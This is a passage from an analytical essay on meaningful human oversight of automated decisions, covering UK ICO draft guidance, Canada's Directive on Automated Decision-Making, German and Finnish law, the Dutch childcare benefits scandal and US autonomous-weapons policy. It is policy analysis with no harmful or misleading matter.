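On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) uses the term "automated decision-making" only for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer must have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement, and the reviewer has to be involved before the decision is applied to anyone.

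The system's designers do not count as meaningful human involvement either. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO reasons that they do their work before any real decision exists, so they cannot directly influence a specific outcome. This is sensible for a rule about individual decisions, but it differs sharply from the philosophical account of control, in which a designer or manager may have more control than the person who signs the decision.

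The draft defines a "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that follows some consideration or analysis and may affect what happens to a person or engage their rights. This definition could also cover a score, even though British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after Brexit. The definition excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. The ICO's example is a till that accepts some payment cards and rejects others, whereas software that assesses whether someone is eligible to rent a property would be covered.

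That distinction could cause trouble in benefits administration, where much of the software applies rules that humans wrote. Robodebt also applied a fixed rule, but the better reading is that it evaluated people's circumstances, since it estimated what someone had earned each fortnight and calculated a debt from that. An agency might argue that such a system merely does arithmetic, so the final guidance would be more useful to public bodies if it included such an example.

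The final guidance may differ from the draft in other ways. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the guidance was still a draft in June. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected the code later in the year. Until both texts are final, an agency has only the statutory phrase and a draft interpretation to work from, and a minister could change the definition.

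### Systems called "decision support"

The draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" because the legal category covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain "a level of human involvement", not because organisations avoid automation.

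This inference is too generous, because the legal test requires more than "a level of" involvement, which even a nominal reviewer provides. The assessment's figures on finance show how much the definition matters. It reports that 55% of the AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but that only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous.

For its report on recruitment, published on the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO spoke with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as decision support, but Inside Privacy reports that the evidence often pointed to no meaningful human involvement. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Their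 applicants were probably missing safeguards that the law required.

The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and if anything they were probably more careful than average. All the interviews took place before the new articles applied, so they show how employers used the label under the old ban but can't show whether permission with safeguards has made anyone more candid. They also don't show how often public agencies mislabel their systems, although the pressures in a busy benefits office are similar.

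One disclosure rule for British public bodies applies even if an official approves every output of an algorithmic tool. Central government departments and their arm's-length bodies must publish details, on a public register, of tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or interact directly with the public. By November 2025, the ICO had counted more than 100 systems on the register, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and scoring risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. However, a claimant can't find out from the register what happened in her own case.

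The ICO could have given clearer directions. One option in the impact assessment was to specify what counts as meaningful involvement at each stage of automation and to commission a review of technical and organisational measures. The ICO expected this option to inspire the most public confidence, but rejected it as slow, expensive and difficult for smaller organisations to implement. The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, and only 2% report no oversight. These answers are weak evidence of how well the outputs are checked, because the official who signs after a minute could also truthfully say that she checks them.

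### The Joint Committee's answer

After an inquiry of more than a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form an objective view without simply being led by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

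Independence is harder to meet than the European regulators' requirements of authority and competence. To meet it, the benefits agency might have to require the official to record her own view before she sees the mark, which would take her more than a minute.

Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee recommended stronger UK GDPR safeguards for automated decisions. The committee also called for a dedicated AI Bill and an independent regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Bill would require anyone who deployed a system with significant effects on people to disclose that they were using AI and what they were using it for. This duty would make the threshold less important if it applied with or without a human reviewer, because a claimant would learn about the model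 even when the agency believed its review was meaningful, and could then question whether it was.

In its later response, the government said it would keep the current framework under review but did not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. For now, what counts as "meaningful" involvement in Britain depends on the ICO, the courts and any regulations a minister makes.

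### Three versions of the sign-off

The official in the benefits agency could spend about a minute signing each of the 100,000 marks, nearly five minutes reviewing each of the 20,000 "refuse" marks while the "pay" marks take effect automatically, or nearly fifty minutes auditing each of 2,000 random claims after every mark has taken effect. The table applies the ICO's draft guidance to each option.

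| What the official does | Is the decision solely automated? | What the agency owes claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Signs every mark | Probably yes, because she cannot review a claim in a minute, but the agency is likely to call it decision support | All the safeguards, which it may not realise |
| Reviews every "refuse" mark | Refusals probably not, if she is trained and five minutes is enough; payments yes | Safeguards for people it pays, but not for people it refuses |
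| Audits a sample afterwards | Yes, because she makes spot checks and makes them too late | All the safeguards |

At the agency that reviews refusals, the people who are refused have fewer rights under these articles than the people who are paid, although they have the most reason to complain. That may be acceptable if the review is good. If five minutes is too short for a proper review, there is a serious problem, because refused claimants have neither a proper review nor the information to show that they didn't get one. They may still have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law, which does not depend on how the agency made its decision.

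With the audit, claimants have the full set of rights, but using them takes up the official's time. If one refused claimant in ten asks for human intervention, the agency has to handle 2,000 requests. At fifty minutes each, they would fill the official's year and leave no time for the audit. Requests are also a poor way to find errors. Suppose that 3,000 of the refusals are wrong, as in the earlier example, and that wrongly refused claimants are no more likely to ask than others. Only 300 of the wrong refusals would then reach her. Reviewing every refusal corrected 1,200, assuming she caught 40% of the errors. Even if she caught 90% of the errors among the requests, about 44% of wrongly refused claimants would have to come forward for her to correct 1,200. She would then need far more time or many more colleagues.

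An agency with the resources for both the audit and the requests may well have more control than either of the others, but the threshold doesn't take this into account. In law, its decisions are as automated as those of an agency that never checks its model, and an agency that signs everything may look better than both until somebody investigates. The AI Act would treat the model as high-risk in all three cases, regardless of who signed or when. But a legislature that wants agencies to audit their models and suspend the ones that fail has to require this directly, because a rule about who takes part in each decision gives agencies no reason to do it.

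## Control by the institution as a whole

A benefits agency can give its official more time, better files and clearer guidance without ever deciding whether a model should mark claims at all. That decision falls under institutional oversight, the control that an organisation and the public have over whether and how to use a system, as opposed to the review of single outputs.

### Justifying a system before using it

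Green wants governments to regulate the decision to adopt an algorithm, and to stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard against bad ones. He accepts that research may produce better reviewers, but even a perfect reviewer only corrects wrong outputs. If police use facial recognition to watch a neighbourhood, a reviewer who catches every false match leaves the surveillance in place and makes it harder to oppose.

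Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision must justify doing so in a written report. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency must ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show it to be accurate and fair at the task, and outsiders can examine its code, data and development. He doesn't define trustworthiness by whether people trust the algorithm, since they often trust bad algorithms and mistrust good ones. The evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher.

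| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

The benefits agency might have to split its model in two. Checking whether savings fall below a limit takes almost no discretion, so a well-tested system could do it with little human involvement. Green warns that too much involvement could make such decisions worse. Judging whether someone had good reason to leave a job takes a lot of discretion, and people should do that without the model unless the agency can show that it helps them.

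Where people and an algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public to find the obvious failures, then laboratory trials with the staff who will do the job. A trial at the benefits agency would have shown that reviewing every mark added errors while reviewing only the "refuse" marks removed them, and the agency could have chosen the second arrangement before anyone lost a payment. Monitoring would continue after launch, because people change how they use an algorithm over time. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required such a trial.

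The agency then publishes its report, and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has reviewed and approved it. Green offers two models for this review. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public meeting on its uses and effects. When American federal agencies write regulations, they follow a "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final rule responds to them. The two are less alike than Green suggests, because a city council can refuse approval, whereas an agency that has collected comments still makes the decision itself, subject to review by the courts.

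The report would also change who takes the blame. If a manager has signed a statement that officials can catch the model's errors in a minute, and it turns out they can't, she'll find it hard to accuse them of carelessness.

### Building in distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux agrees with Green that oversight needs fixing at the level of institutions. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office limit the damage a bad government can do, so people can risk trusting one. Laux calls for the same "institutionalised distrust" towards the people who oversee AI, including those who review other overseers' work.

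He distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is final, such as the official who signs the marks, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. People in either position may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An official may be bored or rushed, and an auditor hoping for another contract may go easy on a developer.

Laux derives six principles. Agencies should justify their oversight with evidence. Auditors should serve for limited periods, and groups should make some of the decisions that individuals now make. No single oversight body should gather too much power. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal or sue, and the public should be able to see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

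These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors protects them from capture but may also remove them just when they have learned how the system fails. Group decisions can cancel out individual errors or amplify them. The EU's AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches, which is too few to gain much from pooling judgments. The principles deal with bad incentives more reliably than with incompetence, by Laux's own assessment, so an agency whose officials are honest but untrained would gain more from training than from rotation.

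He also sees a limit to Green's demand for evidence. An agency can count injuries or wrong payments, but it can't measure whether reviewers protect fundamental rights until people agree on what a good outcome is. A report full of figures may hide disagreement about that.

### Cost, delay, capture and indifference

Institutional oversight is expensive. If the benefits agency wants to test its official on real claims, it has to establish the right answer for a random sample of 4,000 to find about 200 wrong marks. At fifty minutes each, that would take two officials a full year. The expense seems justified for a system that marks 100,000 claims a year. A small town couldn't justify it for software that allocates parking permits, and Green would apply his process only when the stakes are high enough. Agencies that buy the same product could share test results, although each would still have to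 test its own reviewers.

Delay can do harm too. If officials working without the model made 8,000 errors a year against the model's 5,000, each month of deliberation would leave about 250 more people with a wrong decision. The agency could reduce this harm by starting with a small share of claims and checking every one. Delay is a weaker objection to deliberating where a mistake would be hard to reverse, for example if a family loses its home over a wrong refusal, since correcting the file won't return the home.

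Those whom the process is meant to restrain may also come to control it. The agency writes the report, often with the supplier's help, and may choose and pay the experts who examine it. Publishing the evidence makes it easier to spot experts who favour the agency, and rotating the experts gives them less to gain from doing so. But neither helps if nobody outside the agency has the skill or the time to read the evidence.

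Public participation is the weakest part of the proposal, and Green calls it an open challenge. Few benefits claimants will comment on an error table, while suppliers and professional associations are more likely to attend consultations. The public may also approve of a harmful system because it targets unpopular groups. Green's forbidden uses and Laux's right to go to court offer some protection against this, since neither depends on public approval. In the Netherlands, politicians of many parties wanted a hard line on benefit fraud, so a vote on fraud detection might well have favoured the system that later ruined thousands of families.

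### From adoption to suspension

Green focuses on the period before launch. A benefits agency also has to make decisions for as long as the model runs, and each decision requires someone with the authority to make it and a record to base it on.

| Step | Who could decide | Power needed | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The agency head, with approval from an elected body | To refuse the model, even an accurate one | The justification and the alternatives |
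| Purchase | Buyers and lawyers | To inspect and test the software, and to leave the contract | The contract and every version supplied |
| Testing | Testers who don't answer to the project's manager | To fail the model or the review process | Test cases and error rates, including those for particular groups |
| Launch | A named senior official | To postpone the launch or restrict it to some claims | A signed approval with conditions |
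| Monitoring | A team of analysts | To obtain case data and require changes | Outcomes, overrides and software changes |
| Complaint | A reviewer or tribunal | To correct the decision and refer similar cases | The complaint, the outcome and the model version |
| Suspension | A named official, and a body outside the agency | To stop the model and freeze its effects | The reason, the cases affected and the conditions for restarting |

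Agencies often assign complaints to people who have no power to suspend the model. All 50 seasonal workers who appealed could win without anyone noticing that the same fault had affected every case. Someone has to review the results together and then either stop the model or take the problem to a person who can. A complaint that reaches the analysts is more useful for finding and stopping such a fault than another override.

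To suspend a model, an agency also needs another workable way to decide claims. One official can decide about 2,000 claims a year at fifty minutes each, so an agency that switched off its model would need about fifty officials to handle 100,000 claims a year. If it has let most of them go, the manager has the authority to switch off the model but not enough staff to replace it. She might still let the model's "pay" marks take effect and have people examine the 20,000 refusals, which would take about ten officials. An agency should plan for suspension before it launches the model, while it still employs people who know how to decide a claim.

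Stopping a model doesn't undo the actions an agency has already taken based on its output. The agency may have started to recover debts or shared a fraud warning with other departments. A useful suspension power therefore covers these actions too, and lets somebody pause debt collection while the agency investigates.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has one of the most complete sets of rules for its own use of AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and applies to departments but not to private firms. It makes a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for assessing a system before launch, testing it for bias, monitoring its results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

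According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that helps an officer make an administrative decision, even if it only produces a score or a summary for the officer to read. A Canadian benefits agency therefore couldn't avoid its duties under the directive by adding a nominal reviewer, as it might under a law on solely automated decisions.

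How much the directive requires depends on the system's impact level, which ranges from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The table shows some of the requirements as they stood in April 2024.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least two | At least two |
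| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so a Level IV system needs political approval from outside the department that wants it. This requirement comes closer to Green's approval stage than most policies do, though neither parliament nor the public votes on the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a final decision by a human as compulsory at the top two levels.

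Departments determine their level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these measures, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. Level III starts at 51% of the maximum risk score.

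Suppose the benefits agency's model scores 95 points for risk. That is 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the agency earns 62 of the 77 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the model drops to Level II. The system may then decide by itself, and the head of the department no longer has to approve it. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but here consultation and good data may let the agency drop two other safeguards.

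The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it means that not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower a system's risk score. Departments have to complete the assessment again before launch and publish the result, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a score that is too low. The government may also ask for supporting documents.

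The directive has strong rules on buying software. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the government's right to access and test it, for instance for an audit or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. The rules on expert review are weaker, since a department can use a contracted vendor as its reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends, but does not require, including people from affected groups in consultations where possible.

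The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. That would connect individual cases to the system, which the 50 seasonal workers needed. It also proposed that recourse be timely, effective and easy to use, and that before a system goes live, a senior official send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* summarised the changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada.

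The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own enabling statute. It excludes national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow it there as far as they can. Departments can apply to an internal review board for an exception. Since the directive is an instruction from the government to itself, ministers can change it without parliament's approval.

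Canada has also published a register of its AI systems since November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and found that 86% of the systems served the government internally and about a fifth used personal information. Nearly a quarter of the entries didn't specify what data the system used. The register rarely stated how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, even for security screening and medical assessments. Some entries described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning that the system could be wrong.

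Das and colleagues studied only what the register discloses, so an entry that omits training doesn't show that staff had none. But a citizen who reads the entry can't tell whether staff were trained. Das and colleagues conclude that registers of this kind risk offering visibility without a way to contest anything.

### Britain's playbook and register

The British arrangements require less. The Artificial Intelligence Playbook's principle of control "at the right stages" fits a life-cycle view well, but the playbook is only guidance. Each department decides who may launch a system and who may suspend it, and a department that gives nobody the power to suspend a system breaks no law.

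For the public register, departments complete the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which they name a tool's owner, explain its role in a decision, and describe the data, risks, human review and routes of appeal. This information is useful to a journalist or a claimants' charity, but nobody has to approve an entry before the tool goes live. A department could also record that an official reviews every output without stating how much time the official has. Readers would learn far more if departments published the results of tests on reviewers, which a department that had run Green's trials would already have.

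Canada differs from Britain partly in timing. A Canadian department has to finish and publish its assessment before launch, while the system is still easy to change. An entry on the British register mainly helps people question a tool that already exists, and neither country gives them the power to stop one.

### Full automation in Germany and Finland

German and Finnish law, by contrast, allow some administrative decisions to be fully automated. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits this only if another legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or margin of judgment. An authority could automate the calculation of a fee from a fixed table, but not a decision whether to waive a debt because of hardship. The Act also requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides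 and the automated process would miss.

The German tax code shows how officials can oversee automated decisions without reviewing every case. Tax offices may issue assessments automatically and use risk management software to choose which returns need a human. Officials must check those returns and a sufficient random sample of others. The random sample is valuable because it can reveal what the software fails to flag. Officials can also select other cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the software meets its aims. The code is much weaker on transparency, since it forbids publishing details of the risk system where that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

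Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, lets an authority automate a decision only if no part of the case calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the law. This excludes a model that learned its own rules from past cases, however accurate it is. Someone who receives an automated decision must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct it, and a human handles the request. The authority need not offer this if it has granted everything the person asked for.

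Responsibility was a main reason for the Finnish reform. Finnish officials are personally liable for what they do in office, and the parliament's constitutional committee worried that nobody would be answerable for a decision no official had made. The law therefore requires authorities to document the rules, define who is responsible for them and for quality control, and publish a formal decision before they start using the process. An official answers for the design and doesn't have to claim to have read each file. This comes close to meeting the tracing condition, because the person responsible has to understand the process well enough to approve it.

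These laws openly acknowledge automation, but they depend on the line between applying a rule and exercising judgment. An agency under pressure may present a judgment, such as Robodebt's estimate of fortnightly earnings, as a rule. Rules written by humans can also be unlawful or cruel, and full automation then applies them to everyone, with no official who might hesitate. Both laws mainly cover decisions, but when a risk score is used only to select people for investigation, a person may still formally make the decision.

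### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Risk scoring worked this way in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

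Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who examined the selected files knew the score was high but not why the model had chosen them. This is a bad way to start a review, because an official who doesn't know why the model chose a file can't object when one of the reasons is nationality. She will instead search the file until she finds a problem, and childcare paperwork usually contains one, such as a missing signature or a late payment.

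Small faults had extreme consequences. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €10,000, received €9,000 from the state and owed the remaining €1,000 herself, but paid only €800. A proportionate calculation would give her 90% of the €9,800 spent and reclaim €180. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, and would have reclaimed the whole €9,000. Many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence couldn't get an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost their homes, and some had their children taken into care.

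Investigators also selected families without the model, by targeting whole groups of parents who used a childminding agency suspected of fraud. In one case that began in 2014, they stopped the allowances of several hundred families without establishing what each family had done. Blaming the scandal on an algorithm is therefore misleading. The model and the investigators chose the families, but the repayment rule ruined them, and it would have ruined other families if the authority had chosen files at random.

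Parents did object, but the tax authority often took far longer than the law allowed to answer them, and parents and courts received incomplete files. Going to court was little help, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. Each appeal confirmed that rule until the court changed its position in October 2019. Dutch parents had human reviewers, a right to object and a right to go to court, which is more than many proposals for human control would give them.

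People inside and outside the authority recognised the problem much earlier. In March 2017 one of its own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards the families in the 2014 case and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman reported on the same case and called the families' treatment disproportionately harsh. Palmen and the Ombudsman could make recommendations but could not make the authority stop. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

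The other countries' designs and Green's trials address how families were selected, but not a repayment rule that the highest court considered correct. Canada's assessment would probably have exposed the use of nationality before launch, since the questionnaire covers protected characteristics, but Canada's own tax agency is exempt from the directive. Parents could have learned from a British-style register that a model existed, though not that it had selected them. German law would have provided a random sample, from which an honest analyst could have learned whether high scores indicated more fraud. The Finnish ban on learned rules would not obviously have applied, because officials made the final decisions. Green's trials might have shown that reviewers who don't know the reason for a flag can't correct it.

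No one outside the benefits department had the power to suspend recovery in all similar cases in response to a pattern of complaints. With that power, the Ombudsman could have made the authority stop collecting these debts in August 2017, 26 months before the Council of State reversed its position. The families in the 2014 case needed help sooner. A rule that payments continue until an official has evidence against the particular family would have helped them more, though some money would have been lost to fraudsters. A pause could not have fixed the law itself. Parliament had to do that, and it added hardship provisions in 2020.

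## Control set in advance: weapons and software agents

A power to pause debt recovery could have helped the Dutch families because the tax authority collected its debts over months. The US Army's C-RAM gun system leaves no time for such a pause. It detects and tracks an incoming rocket or mortar round, then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at it. DiNapoli notes that an operator certifies the target, but in so short a window that some critics don't count the operator as in the loop. Software agents are also hard to supervise, because even if each step is slow enough for a person to check, there are too many steps to check them all.

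People have to exercise most of their control over weapons and software agents before these systems start. Control set in advance means limiting a system's task, where and when it operates, and which tools and permissions it can use, then monitoring it and keeping a reliable way to stop it. These limits are meant to keep the system in situations where it responds to the relevant reasons and facts. For example, a benefits agency could give a software agent read-only access to earnings records, limited to the claims it is working on and expiring at the end of the day.

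Stopping a system can be hard because the people doing it must know who or what is in charge. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed from one station on the bridge to another without the crew realising, and they tried to regain it as the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy first blamed the crew, but DiNapoli cites a later finding by the National Transportation Safety Board that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

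### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It replaced a version from 2012. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the remaining requirements set control in advance, and they vary a good deal in how specific they are.

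| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that allows "appropriate levels" of it | How much judgment, whose, and at what moment |
| Time and place | The weapon keeps to a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else ends the engagement or asks an operator for input | Any maximum period or area |
| Testing | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, that give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon | The acceptable failure rate, though an under secretary must oversee work on minimum thresholds |
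| Stopping | Clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions, and feedback on the system's status | How quickly the stop must work, and whether it must work after launch |

The rule on time and place is the most useful of these. A weapon that can't finish its task within the limits has to stop or get its operator's permission to continue, and silence doesn't count as permission. But the limits depend on what the commander intends, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a whole city complies as fully as one who intends ten minutes over a single airfield.

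Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantially changed version must go through both approvals again. This resembles the adoption stage that Green wants for civilian algorithms, but everyone who approves the weapon works for the department that wants it.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption makes sense for a system like C-RAM, which has a narrow task and operates in surroundings its users know well.

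Other gaps are harder to defend. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so an agent that attacks computer networks doesn't need these approvals. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as three technologies DiNapoli describes, which the US military tested together in 2020. One compiled data about possible targets, another produced coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. If an operator approves each strike from the list these technologies generate, the weapon counts as only semi-autonomous, even if the operator has no time to question the list.

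The directive binds only one department. It doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out. Because the directive covers only the department's own use, the department can also loosen it without asking Congress. The pressure to field autonomous weapons is growing. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

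### Judgment or control

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was already in the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the directive's ambiguities. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, suggests the department might have preferred to keep the phrase because it had become a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations, and changing it would have been very significant. Even the basic terms remain in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the department's definitions instead of replacing them.

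"Meaningful human control" is no more precise, but it requires something different. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but whether she has also kept control depends on the definition. DiNapoli compares four definitions published between 2014 and 2017. Three of them, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36 and the Red Cross, require some ability to intervene or abort the attack. The fourth, from CNAS, requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training, and it is the only one that would clearly allow the launch.

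The United States has repeatedly rejected "control" as the international standard. DiNapoli thinks it has sometimes read the word too narrowly, to mean manual control. American diplomats say machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and he asks how a state could ensure that without controlling the machines.

### DiNapoli's case, and the case against it

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the defence department to stop describing human control in terms of loops and adopt meaningful human control for the whole targeting process, including the software that suggests targets. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers before the system is used, as operators who take part in its work, or as supervisors who monitor and correct it. If they do less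 in one role, they must do more in the others.

He compares this to a father walking through a park with his own four-year-old and a neighbour's. The father can let his own child walk ahead because he has spent years teaching her to stop at the road, but he may have to grab the other child's hand. Commanders can reasonably leave a well-tested weapon more freedom, as the father does with his own child.

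The comparison works only if the tests resemble the place where the weapon will be used. The father knows the road and has seen his daughter stop at it, whereas an enemy tries to create situations the testers never thought of. DiNapoli accepts that operators need not understand a system's code, and argues that developers can understand an opaque system by testing it extensively, just as Kepler described the motion of the planets before Newton explained it. But an enemy, unlike a planet, can change its behavior to mislead the people studying it.

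DiNapoli reports the opposing view of Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that human control over AI weapons is a dangerous illusion. They expect war to become so fast and dependent on data that humans will lack both the time and the mental capacity to assess the data independently of the machine. They also think competition between states pushes only towards more automation. DiNapoli answers that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. He adds that an argument from military competition would count against any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

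His second answer is strong, since states do accept rules that require them to give up an advantage. His first holds only if the supervisor has a source of information besides the system itself and enough time to use it. A conductor who can't play the oboe can still hear a wrong note, but the supervisor of a drone swarm may learn what it hit only from the swarm's own sensors. Without that information and time, supervision isn't real control, and the designers and testers have to provide nearly all of it. The Red Cross doubts that control during design and testing can make up for having little or none during the attack.

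One of DiNapoli's own examples gives some support to that doubt. An armed drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they reach a quieter one, and fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. The strike is lawful because the drone took precautions and the civilian deaths weren't excessive. But one block further on there would have been no civilians, and a human might have waited. DiNapoli uses the case to show why war needs human beings. It also shows that designers can't settle every such choice in advance, because they would have had to foresee this one and program the drone to wait.

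Control in advance is therefore much more convincing for C-RAM than for this drone. Deciding whom to kill in a city raises many moral questions that depend on who is standing nearby and that designers could not have considered, while shooting down a rocket heading for a base raises few such questions.

DiNapoli regards the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as an advantage. He compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a standard that can adapt to new technology. Courts have defined that standard largely by applying it in public, case by case. Officials who review weapons in secret can't define "meaningful" or "appropriate" this way, so outsiders won't learn what those words require.

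### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a final report that contains elements of a possible agreement but does not settle its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference that November to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

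The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker result. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions had been cancelled earlier because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

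The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that the month before, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. More states supported the resolution than the hundred or so that wanted binding rules, perhaps because an "instrument" can also be a political declaration.

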